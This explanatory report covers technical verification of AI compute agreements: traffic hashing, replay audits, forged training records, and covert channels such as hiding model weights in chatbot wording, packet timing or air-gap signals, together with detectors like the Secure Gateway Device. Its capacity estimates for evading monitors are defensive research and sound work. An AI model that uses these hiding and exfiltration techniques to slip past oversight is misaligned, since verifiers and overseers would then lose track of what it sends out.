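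An agreement could require operators to leave confidential computing off on monitored links. Baker and colleagues suggest this for regular operation when the hardware has no safe way to disclose keys. Cankaya argues that customers would lose little, since taps at the edge could catch a dishonest operator sending customer data out of the building. But those taps would only catch data that leaves over the network. Customers would also have to trust an unfamiliar monitoring system, and some would probably object. Governments would have to agree in advance which links may carry traffic that nobody can decrypt. Otherwise, an operator could cite its customers' privacy whenever a recording looked suspicious.

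Confidential computing can also help with verification. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes extending it to entire data centres, so that the chips themselves can prove to outsiders what code they run. This may suit a regulator that trusts NVIDIA, but probably not a rival government.

### Beside the chip

The closest position for a tap is on the accelerator's own connections to its memory and to other accelerators. A tap there could record the data and also the kernels, the small programs that specify what the accelerator calculates. Baker and colleagues consider this very difficult with existing hardware. Manufacturers package the memory together with the chip, leaving no cable to tap, and do not publish the design of the fastest links. The tap would also have to keep up with much faster traffic than on a network. A Rubin accelerator exchanges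 up to 22 terabytes a second with its memory and 3.6 with other accelerators, by NVIDIA's figures, whereas a server's network connections carry roughly a tenth of a terabyte a second.

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to build the monitor into the hardware from the start. A secure processor would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof case and could inspect the data and instructions passing in and out. Both sides would vet the processor's design, so neither would have to trust the accelerator's maker as much. The monitor could also enforce rules, and early versions of the proposal emphasised servers that block forbidden work. Encryption might be less of an obstacle too, because the processor could inspect data before encrypting it.

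The drawback is that manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the accelerator and produce millions of monitors, one for each accelerator. Accelerators already in use would need new servers or have to rely on taps further out. Baker and colleagues think those taps capture too little to be an independent guarantee, and may be more useful as a supplement to rerunning parts of the declared work. Cankaya is more optimistic about taps at the edge, provided the operator can't hide instructions and results in permitted traffic.

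## Recording traffic and checking it against the operator's account

Recorded network traffic shows little until someone works out what it was for, but reading it would expose the operator's secrets. Designers of verification systems therefore have the verifier keep short fingerprints of the traffic while the operator keeps the traffic itself. A closed cluster of computers later checks a random sample of the traffic against the fingerprints and the operator's declaration. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers had mostly agreed on the outline of such a system, with devices outside the AI chips and a checking cluster that can send out very little.

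### From a chatbot's answer to a verdict

The fingerprint is a hash commitment. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the string, or to find other data that gives the same string. Once the verifier has the hash, the operator can't pass off different data as the original.

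Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from 2026, follows a single chatbot request through the process. The recording goes on all the time:

1. The request enters a pod over a tapped link. The answer leaves the same way, mixed with staff logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets, without knowing where one answer ends and the next begins.
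3. The hashes leave over a fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive them and note when they arrived.
4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each run of hashes contains, such as the answer to a particular request.

The audit can come months later:

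6. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them into the audit cluster over a one-way link.
7. The operator supplies the matching traffic, its manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation.
8. The cluster hashes the traffic to confirm that it is the original, reassembles the prompt and the answer, and runs the declared model on the prompt again. This is the replay.
9. If the answers match, the cluster checks the work against the rules, for instance whether the model is on an approved list, and releases a verdict.

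Cankaya has the two receivers, not the tap, timestamp each hash, because a compromised tap could leak data through the last digits of its timestamps.

The operator commits to everything before it learns what the verifier will ask about, so a lie has to be consistent across the whole record. The verifier can also challenge old hashes again with better tools, so the lie has to withstand checks by software that doesn't exist yet.

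An operator that can't produce the traffic behind a hash has failed the audit. A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The operator may have lied, but a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit could also cause the mismatch. The audit deters nobody if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but an agreement that treats every mismatch as a violation won't last long. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, but doesn't specify a procedure.

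The operator also has to store a lot of data. The 256-accelerator unit described earlier sends about 96 megabytes a second, or roughly 8 terabytes a day. Most of this is formatting. The tokens take up only about 130 gigabytes a day at four bytes each, so the operator could store just those and regenerate the rest when challenged. Regenerating the same packets would require special network software, because an ordinary operating system may divide the same data into packets differently each time.

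A bigger difficulty is traffic that no model produced. Ideally, rerunning the declared work would account for almost everything that leaves the pod, but replaying a model can't reproduce an engineer's login session. Cankaya treats this as an open question. The more unexplained traffic the verifier accepts, the more room an operator has to send something forbidden.

### What the verifier learns

Outside the building, the verifier receives only hashes and verdicts, and it can't turn a hash back into a conversation. It could guess a predictable message, hash the guess and compare the two hashes, but this is much harder when each hash covers many packets. The number of hashes reveals roughly how much traffic the pod handles.

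The audit cluster is a greater risk to the operator, because computers that the verifier trusts handle the real data there. Cankaya would put the cluster inside the operator's building and cut it off from all other networks. It would contain at least three computers from separate supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them would receive the same inputs, and nothing would leave unless their verdicts agreed. The operator's equipment would then convert the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, and change its timing, which removes messages hidden in the light or its timing. A splitter would return a copy of the signal to the verifier's computer, which could then check that the operator hadn't altered the verdict.

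The trusted computers have to be very simple to be secure, so they can't run a large model. Each one instead sends the prompt to an ordinary accelerator, which doesn't need to be trusted. The trusted computer withholds the answer that the operator recorded, so even a sabotaged accelerator can't fake a match with it.

Some information could still leak. The verifier's computer could be programmed to disagree, which would block a verdict and so signal one bit to the outside. Cankaya suggests limiting how many such faults the operator must tolerate, and warns that even a few bits could matter when the computers are handling model weights and customers' data.

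A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the audit cluster. It would let the operator prove that a model produced a certain answer without revealing the weights, so the verifier's computers would never handle the operator's secrets. These proofs take a lot of computation, but the amount may be manageable for a small sample. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2020, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 30 A100s could produce about 3,200 proofs a day. However, such proofs work with whole numbers and don't exactly reproduce the rounding in an accelerator's arithmetic.

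### Three versions of the design

The protocol that Baker and colleagues sketched in 2025 puts the taps closest to the chips. The taps log random samples of everything that enters or leaves each accelerator, or each server if tapping accelerators proves too difficult. The samples include kernels, and the verifier reruns some of these on chips that both sides have secured to confirm that the instructions do what they should. It then checks whether the kernels and data fit the declared code and nothing else.

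These taps could catch an undeclared gradient exchange while training was still under way. But Baker and colleagues described matching the low-level instructions to the declared code as an unsolved problem. They suggested that an analyst could either predict from the declared code which kernels and data it should produce, perhaps with a compiler that both sides trust, or reconstruct the code from the kernels.

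Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a kind of digital perimeter. Network hardware commits to all the traffic that passes through it, and both sides inspect and monitor the data centre to make sure the operator has no other network hardware. The operator later reveals the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured, and the verifier can run tests there without disclosing their content. They think off-chip devices in general might take only several months of focused work to build and install, but they are less sure about this scheme and say its difficulty and cost at scale still need research.

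They also describe a way to make the operator wait for approval. Hardware would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from the operator and one from the verifier, and the verifier would release its key only after the checks. An operator that had spent heavily on the training run would then have a strong reason to cooperate. The method requires hardware that can identify which outgoing data to encrypt, which would have to be provided by confidential computing or a FlexHEG-style processor.

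The system that Cankaya describes draws the perimeter around a pod of a few hundred accelerators and hashes everything on its uplink. The uplink carries prompts and answers, which have an obvious meaning, whereas the numbers that accelerators exchange with one another mean little on their own. The cluster replays the declared model and compares answers, so nobody has to match kernels to code, a problem that Baker and colleagues left unsolved. A matching replay shows that the declared model could have produced the answer, but not what else the accelerators did that day. To find extra work that stays inside the pod, the verifier would need compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time.

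Monitoring a permitted training run requires either a perimeter around the entire training cluster or taps inside the cluster that sample gradients and checkpoints. Starting with inference therefore seems sensible, even though many agreements would aim to control training.

The designs also differ on where to examine the operator's sensitive data. A neutral data centre gives both sides only one site to guard, but the operator has to send its most sensitive data there. Putting a cluster in every data centre keeps the data on site, but it could then leak from many more places. Cankaya prefers the second arrangement from the operator's point of view, and leaves it to governments to say what they would consider secure enough.

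### How many challenges are enough

The verifier can afford to replay only a small part of the record. Suppose that a fraction p of the operator's records are false and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each check misses the lie with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, a verifier who issues 3,200 challenges has a 96% chance of catching the lie. If only 0.01% are false, the verifier needs about 30,000 challenges for a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p challenges, where p is the fraction of records that are false. For a given p, the number of challenges is the same whether the data centre has a thousand accelerators or a million.

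These odds favour the verifier because a state that cheats on a treaty wants to stay hidden, and the verifier needs to catch only one false record to expose it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. However, Cankaya points out that a patient cheat has the advantage of being able to build a replica of the system and practise in secret.

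The formula holds only if the verifier chooses at random, the operator can't predict the choice, and every check of a false record exposes it. If replays expose only half of the false records they test, the verifier needs about twice as many challenges.

The share of records that are false, p, can be much smaller than the share of computing that is forbidden. If 40% of a data centre's records are false because 40% of its accelerators are secretly training a model, ten challenges are enough for 99% confidence. But an operator that trains inside one very large pod and sends out only the finished weights might produce very few false records at the edge.

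At the rate given above, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would send out about 290 petabytes in three months. The two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would be 0.0007% of that. If all the records were the same size, the verifier would need about 440,000 challenges to have a 95% chance of finding the model. That is possible if audits are as automated as Cankaya hopes and screen millions of workloads every day. A verifier who could make only a few thousand challenges would almost certainly miss it.

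### True traffic with a false explanation

A matching hash proves that the operator hasn't changed the data, but the operator's explanation of the data can still be false. The simplest lie is to disclose the real computation but misdescribe its purpose. An operator training a model on forbidden biological data could encode the sequences to look like something harmless, then hand over exactly the data and code it used, and every replay would match. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the data has the statistical patterns of its supposed type, tracing samples back to their source, and having a capable AI model inspect them.

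An operator can also lie about the computation itself. Baker and colleagues describe an honest declaration as faithful, meaning that running the declared work gives the claimed results, and unique, meaning that nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without doing the work. Replay tests only whether a declaration is faithful.

Much of the research on forged training records concerns proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to show that somebody trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run, and the verifier reruns the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints to see whether the first leads to the second. In 2023, Choi and colleagues extended the idea to proof-of-training-data, which also aims to establish what data the model learned from.

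An operator could forge such a record by joining pieces of different runs, for example by starting with checkpoints from a harmless run and continuing with checkpoints from a forbidden one. Every segment would replay correctly except the one containing the join. If there are 10,000 segments and the verifier reruns 100 at random, it has a 1% chance of picking that one. Random sampling is therefore poorly suited to finding it, and Baker and colleagues recommend running a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights.

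An operator can also work backwards from the model it wants to explain, by inventing training examples, arranging real ones in a special order, or choosing the starting weights, so that an innocent-looking run appears to end at that model. The main defence is to require that the starting weights and the order of the data be random in a way the verifier can check. For example, the operator could commit to its data first, and both sides could then contribute to the random number used to shuffle it. This defeats any forgery that needs the data in a particular order.

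A third defence deals with operators that leave data out of the declaration or add data they never used. Models tend to do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so the verifier can test each checkpoint on the data that the operator says came just before it. If the checkpoint doesn't do unusually well, the model probably didn't train on that data.

Choi and colleagues ran experiments that supported the use of random starting weights, random data order and memorisation tests. In some of the experiments, the random variation caused by hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues nevertheless describe the experimental testing as limited and warn that someone may find an attack that gets past all the checks. Random ordering is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training, so there is nothing to shuffle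 in advance.

The declared program can be dishonest too. A "training" program might simply read finished weights out of a prepared data file and write them into the model. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every training program to have the same basic structure:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Wᵢ stands for the weights at step i, Xᵢ for the batch of data, f for the model's calculation, L for the error and gᵢ for the gradient. The update rule, u, must be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code. The verifier runs the parts separately and can replace the operator's gradient calculation with its own. The weights can then change only through gradients, so a data file can't overwrite them directly. The operator still has some freedom in how it writes f and L, so inspectors could concentrate on those.

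An operator might hide the time its chips spent on secret work by padding its declared code with calculations the chips never ran, or by claiming to have run a job ten times when it ran it once. The verifier can search for useless calculations and duplicate jobs, and can check whether the finished model is as good as the declared amount of computing should produce. Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to catch than duplicate jobs. An honest programmer's inefficient code may look much like padding.

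Network taps should make these forgeries harder than they were in the original research. With proof-of-learning alone, a forger can assemble the whole record after training. If taps committed to samples of the gradients during training, an invented run must also reproduce those gradients at the right time and in the right order. An operator that planned the deception before training might still manage this, but one that decided to lie afterwards probably couldn't.

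### When honest replays disagree

All of these checks become harder if an honest operator's work doesn't replay exactly. Accelerators round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding.

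The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. In a model with experts, other customers' requests can also affect which experts handle a token. The differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter model. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the token with the highest probability.

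One solution is to remove the variation. Baker and colleagues suggest recording all random seeds, replaying requests in their original batches, and using whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't change the result. By 2025, other researchers had written kernels that give the same result whatever the batch size, as long as the model, software and chip stay the same.

Cankaya argues that operators can keep their usual arithmetic if they avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. They would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model is split across chips and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size, a single number, changes during normal operation. A replay computer can then copy the original order of additions, even on different hardware. Cankaya demonstrated this with a software emulator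 and a model of 4 billion parameters, but hasn't optimised the emulator for speed. It is unclear how slow the method would be for a frontier model, or how much slowness an audit could tolerate.

The other solution is to accept small differences and measure them. A chatbot usually picks tokens with some randomness. The model gives each possible token a score, the program adds random noise to every score, and the highest total wins. A random seed determines the noise, so a verifier that knows the seed can work out which token should have won. DiFR measures how far the operator's token fell short:

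δ = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T × g[c])

Here v is the token the verifier expected, c is the token the operator recorded, ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If the tokens match, δ is zero. If they differ only because rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, δ is very small. A large δ suggests that the operator used a different model or different settings. The verifier averages δ over many tokens. It can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

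Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the two sides shared a seed. They then tried to detect an operator that had secretly cut the precision of a model's weights from 16 bits to 4. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect). A second version, which compares compressed records of the model's internal activations, needed only two tokens. But those records show only that the approved model processed the text, not that the model generated it. An operator could write any text, run it through the approved model and record genuine activations.

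The results were weaker when the verifier's equipment didn't match the operator's. For a 30-billion-parameter model running on a mix of A100 and H200 chips, the standard version of the method couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. With matching equipment, a few thousand tokens were enough. A verifier is more likely to be looking for a different model, which should be much easier to detect than a small change in settings.

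False alarms matter more, because they could outnumber the real detections. Karvonen and colleagues judged their DiFR detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an audit made 3,200 checks at that rate, about 32 honest records would look false. If 0.1% of the records were false, the audit would catch only about three of them. DiFR is good at detecting an operator that serves the wrong model all the time, because the evidence builds up over many answers. To find a rare lie, the verifier would have to recheck every suspicious record more carefully, ideally with an exact replay.

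Training is even harder to replay exactly. Two runs with the same data, order and random seed can end with different weights if they use different types of GPU, because the GPUs round differently and each step builds on the rounding errors of the last. Rerunning short segments between checkpoints limits how far these errors can grow, but the verifier must still decide how much difference to accept. An operator can hide small changes within that margin. Similarly, any freedom that a replay test allows in a chatbot's choice of tokens can carry a hidden message.

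## Hidden messages inside monitored traffic

To run a secret job on a declared chatbot cluster, an operator has to get instructions in, avoid leaving signs of the job elsewhere, and get the results out. The instructions could be hidden in customers' prompts or uploaded pictures, and the results in the chatbot's answers. The taps would hash every packet, and the operator could produce the data behind every hash in an audit, so the verifier could have a complete record of the traffic and still miss the job.

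Hidden messages are hard to block in incoming traffic because prompts and pictures can contain almost anything, and a device that reworded prompts or added faint noise to pictures might make the service worse. Most of the work has therefore focused on outgoing traffic. Cankaya acknowledges in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that his team's device doesn't remove messages hidden in prompts, so it could keep a secret job's results from leaving but couldn't prevent the job itself.

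### Where a message can hide

Data crosses a network in packets, each with a payload (the content) and headers (addresses and other delivery details). Some header fields can hold almost any value, like the random numbers that Simmons used for his subliminal channel. One example from Cankaya and colleagues is the port number that a computer picks when it opens a connection. A customer who picks port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1 sends one hidden bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that comes to about 10 megabytes a day. A machine that can choose freely among 28,232 ports could send nearly 15 bits per connection.

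The timing of packets can also carry a message. On a 1-gigabit link full of large packets, small changes in the gaps between them can carry about 82,000 bits a second, or one bit per packet. The order of packets can carry more if the operator controls many connections at once. A thousand packets from different connections can leave in 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × … × 1) orders, enough to encode about 8,500 bits. Properties of light that an ordinary receiver ignores, such as polarisation, could also carry a signal.

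Messages can also be hidden in payloads. A chatbot can encode a message in its choices between equally good words, and a status report can encode one in the last digit of a chip temperature, which nobody can check. An operator could even encode a message in the length of an answer by cutting it off after a chosen number of tokens and blaming a broken chip.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove the hiding places that a later audit can't check. It would sit on the lines into and out of the data centre, just inside the point where the operator decrypts outside traffic. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator keeps the keys for the audit. The operator could then hide a message in its choice of keys, so the two sides might have to generate the keys together.

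Each outgoing packet first reaches an active warden, which sets fields with no function, such as padding, to zero. It can't set every field to zero, because some have to be unpredictable. For instance, a connection begins with a random sequence number, and an attacker who could guess it could insert forged packets into the connection. The warden therefore needs random numbers, but a party that chose them could hide messages in them.

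A coin-flip protocol solves this. The operator and the verifier each have a device that picks a number and sends the other side a hash of it. After both hashes arrive, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. The hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, and the warden has to use them in order.

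The warden also stores each original value, using about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies reach the right program. It then holds packets for around 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed, which removes most of the timing signal. Receiving the light signal and generating a new one removes anything hidden in the original's polarisation or colour.

A hash processor computes hashes of the payloads and sends them to the verifier on a separate fibre. Each hash has to cover enough text that the verifier can't recover the words by hashing guesses. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could recover plausible passages of just under seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would prevent this.

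### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya doubts that rival states could build such a device the obvious way, using a chip that both sides have inspected. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any components, and an inspector with an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades, without success, to build electronics that both sides could trust.

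The Secure Gateway Device instead uses processors that only one side trusts, and lets the other side watch what goes in and out of them. That side watches through passive optical splitters, which have no electronics and are much easier to inspect than a chip. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the watching side from sending anything back.

If the warden writes a port number of its own instead of the agreed random one, either side would notice, because both receive a copy of its output and know which number should come next. If the verifier's hash processor sends part of a customer's conversation instead of a hash, the operator can tell by computing the correct hash itself. The hash processor might also leak information through the timing of its hashes, so the operator has its own re-timing device on that line. The verifier checks the device's output to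 confirm that the hashes are unchanged. Splitters on both sides of the warden would show the operator whether the warden had edited any answers.

A splitter only records forbidden payloads for a later audit, so it can reveal cheating but can't stop it. This is probably enough against an operator that wants to stay in the agreement. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes such an operator, one that exploits any gap it safely can but loses if the verifier catches it once. An operator that had decided to quit could send the weights out and accept the consequences.

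Nobody had built the device when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in 2026. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than the 100-gigabit links the device is meant for. Other researchers have built wardens that run at 100 gigabits a second, but those rely on everyone trusting the warden's owner. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want security specialists to attack the device, which seems essential because the design depends on each side noticing every trick the other might try.

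### What still gets through

Some timing signals remain even if the warden holds packets for 10 milliseconds. A 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in each 10-millisecond window, so an operator can encode about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second, by choosing how many to send. The order of packets could carry far more. To prevent both, the warden could give every connection a fixed number of packets per window and send the connections in a set order. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to carry much less information but don't estimate how much.

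Faked hardware failures can carry very little hidden information. When Meta trained Llama 3, it had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 failures a day. An operator who chooses where each failure cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens can encode log₂(8,000) ≈ 13 bits per failure, or about 1,000 bits a day. The verifier could look for unusual failure rates, or the warden could add fake failures to obscure the signal.

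That estimate covers only broken hardware, but the operator could also fake software errors, which are probably more common. If a cluster answers 10,000 requests a second and the operator uses a fake software error to end one in 10,000 early, the choice of which request to end again sends out 13 bits every second, or about a million bits a day. An agreement would need to limit errors of every kind.

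### How much a chatbot's wording can hide

The largest remaining channel is the model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured this channel for a related problem, in which a thief controls an AI company's server and hides the model's weights in the answers sent to users. Anthropic already limits how much data can leave its servers, but the paper notes that it can't easily limit the answers, because sending them is the purpose of the service. Under an arms-control agreement, the operator would be in the same position as the thief.

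Their verifier replays each answer with its random seed, as DiFR does, to work out which tokens an honest server could have produced at each position. Without risking detection, the thief can hide one bit at a position with two possible tokens and nothing at a position with only one. In these experiments, only about 2% of positions allowed more than one token.

Some honest tokens still look wrong in the replay, so the verifier treats an unlikely token as suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices (about the top eight in the main results) and as dangerous otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the capacity available without verification, while the test would falsely flag fewer than one honest token in 10,000.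 If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

Cankaya and colleagues applied this result to a large data centre. The 30-billion-parameter model chooses from about 152,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is roughly 0.1 bits. With 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the hidden channel could carry

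200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bits = 40 megabits a second.

That is enough to move a terabyte in 2.3 days. The time is much shorter than 200 days because a cluster of this size would send out about 74 terabytes of tokens a day instead of one. The estimate assumes that every accelerator is serving customers at full speed and that the operator can alter every answer. The 0.1 bits is also an upper limit, and a real code would probably carry less.

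False alarms are a more immediate problem. The same cluster produces 400 million tokens a second. If the verifier replayed them all, an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens would produce 40,000 false alarms a second. Checking a small sample reduces that number, but Rinberg and colleagues still leave whoever runs the system to decide how many suspicious tokens amount to a violation.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. On four models, it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers. This is roughly the expected rate, since those runs contained 50,000 to 110,000 tokens. The policy also missed every run of one attack, which hid its message by choosing among the model's most likely tokens and so never produced a dangerous one.

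One proposed test combines weak evidence from many answers. It looks for tokens that differ from the replay even though the expected token had won by a clear margin, because rounding rarely causes such mismatches. The test first measures how often they occur in honest answers. It then keeps a running score, like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, answer by answer, that the rate is higher than it should be. If the server is honest, the gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, so the test raises the alarm at that point. Allowing for errors in the initial measurement, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitoring lasts, provided the prompts and equipment don't change.

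This test never raised a false alarm in the experiments. It caught the attack that the simple policy had missed, in every run and typically after 6 to 14 answers. In that attack, the server didn't have the seed, so it couldn't predict which tokens would look wrong. A server that has the seed can limit its changes to tokens where the top two choices are nearly tied. The test caught this second attack in every run on one 32-billion-parameter model at 0.026 hidden bits per token. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it never caught the attack within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

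A data-centre operator runs the servers, so it would normally know the seed. Across the 200,000-accelerator cluster, 0.03 bits per token comes to 12 megabits a second, or a terabyte in just under eight days. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that leaks this slow could limit the theft of large models, but that seems doubtful for a cluster this big. Their test might improve with more data, since they measured the honest rate on only 125 answers per model and had to leave a wide margin for error.

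The attacks in these experiments also relied on an accomplice who could see the probability the model assigned to each token. Many AI companies no longer give customers these probabilities, but withholding them would offer little protection under a treaty, because the operator's accomplice probably has a copy of the permitted model and can calculate them.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest letting the warden, rather than the operator, make the final choice of token. The accelerators would send the warden the scores of about 50 candidates. The warden would add enough noise to cover any rounding differences, then pick one. The exchange would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to generate a token. Someone would need to test whether the noise makes the answers worse.

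### From 40 million bits a second to 100

Cankaya's research note on network taps, last updated in April 2026, puts the hidden capacity of a well-constrained link at about 100 bits a second, 400,000 times lower than the 40-megabit estimate.

The two estimates differ mainly because the note assumes that the verifier can reproduce the model's answers exactly by replay. The choice of words then can't carry a hidden message, so messages can use only what Cankaya calls free variables, details such as chip temperatures and precise timestamps that nobody can recompute. Cluster size explains little of the difference. The note assumes 100,000 accelerators producing 100 million tokens a second, a quarter of the output in the other estimate.

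The capacity of a free variable is the number of free bits in each report multiplied by the number of reports. If 100,000 accelerators each reported their temperature once a second, with four bits that the verifier couldn't check, they could send 400,000 hidden bits a second. A single average for the whole building, sent once a minute, would allow four bits a minute. Cankaya proposes limiting reports in this way, and requiring fixed formats and a fixed order for everything that leaves the data centre. He describes the resulting figures as informed guesses, because he had no data on what other traffic enters or leaves a large AI data centre.

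The assumption about replay is hard to meet. At 100 million tokens a second, a total of 100 bits a second allows one hidden bit per million tokens. In the experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 4,000 and 17,500 tokens per million differed from the replay even when the server was honest. Exact replay would remove those differences, and DeepSeek has released software that makes a large production model give repeatable answers, supposedly with little loss of speed. Until a verifier can replay a whole data centre's work this precisely, it is safer to plan for 40 megabits a second.

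*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a way to measure the leak without requiring an exact match. The verifier records commitments to the encrypted traffic and picks random outputs, and the operator has to show how well a permitted computation predicts them. A token predicted with 99% probability leaves about 0.014 bits unexplained, while one predicted with 50% probability leaves a full bit. An agreement could limit the total unexplained bits. Like the Secure Gateway Device, the design doesn't require either side to trust the other's hardware. So far there is only a sketched plan for a prototype.

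### How much leakage matters

An operator might want to use a secret model to answer questions at scale. Cankaya calculates that exporting 0.1% of the output of the 100,000-accelerator cluster means sending 100,000 tokens a second. At 16 to 32 bits per token, this takes 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second. Less would probably be enough, because ordinary text is predictable and compresses well. A channel of 40 megabits a second would be more than sufficient, but one of 100 bits a second would be far too slow to be useful.

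Other secret jobs have much smaller results. The table below compares a 10,000-token report, a fine-tuned add-on with 700 million parameters, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model, the last two compressed to four bits per parameter. It includes a rate of 5 kilobits a second because MIRI found that tolerating leaks of a few kilobits a second makes a data centre much cheaper to secure.

| Hidden channel | Report | Add-on | Full model |
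|---|---|---|---|
| 40 megabits a second (wording, with imperfect replay) | Under 0.01 seconds | 70 seconds | 28 hours |
| 5 kilobits a second (within MIRI's tolerance) | 34 seconds | 6 days | 25 years |
| 100 bits a second (free variables only) | 28 minutes | 11 months | 1,300 years |
| 1,000 bits a day (faked hardware failures) | 6 months | 7,700 years | 11 million years |

An agreement meant to keep a secretly trained frontier model from leaving the building can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second. The same leak would defeat an agreement that forbids certain uses of a model, such as designing a weapon or searching for flaws in a rival's software, because the model's output may be only a few pages long. An operator might also run forbidden experiments to find a better training method, send out a short description of it, and use it at a site the verifier doesn't know about.

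Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every hidden bit is probably futile. They see the remaining danger as a large secret computation with a very small result, and conclude that the verifier also needs evidence of what the chips inside the building were doing.

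## Routes around the sensor and tampering with it

The Secure Gateway Device limits hidden messages only in traffic that passes through it. An operator with an undeclared fibre out of the building could send data over that fibre instead of hiding it in a chatbot's wording. At 400 gigabits a second, the fibre would carry out the secret trillion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per parameter, in 10 seconds. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their whole design depends on the gateway being the only way out.

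### Paths that no tap covers

An optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick, so an operator could hide one in a wall, a pipe or almost any other solid object. The operator could also send extra light through a declared fibre at a wavelength that the tap's detector doesn't pick up, or avoid cables by hiding radio antennas or ultrasonic transducers, which send and receive sound too high-pitched for people to hear. MIRI cites experiments in which transducers sent 180 kilobits a second across 6 metres of air and 17 megabits a second through 63.5 millimetres of steel. Modems sold for home use can send several megabits a second over power cables.

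Computers also give off unintended signals. For example, memory chips produce faint radio waves, which a program can vary by using the memory in a pattern. In his research note on network taps, Cankaya puts one of the fastest leaks of this kind at about 1,000 bits a second at 3 metres and 100 at 7 metres.

Most others are slower. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) lists 50 bits a second from power supply noise, 900 bits an hour from fan noise, and 8 bits an hour from heat, with the receiver no more than 40 centimetres away. In *PowerHammer* (2018), a program varied the processor's workload to change how much current the computer drew. A probe on the computer's power cable picked up 1,000 bits a second, but one at the electrical panel for the whole floor picked up only 10.

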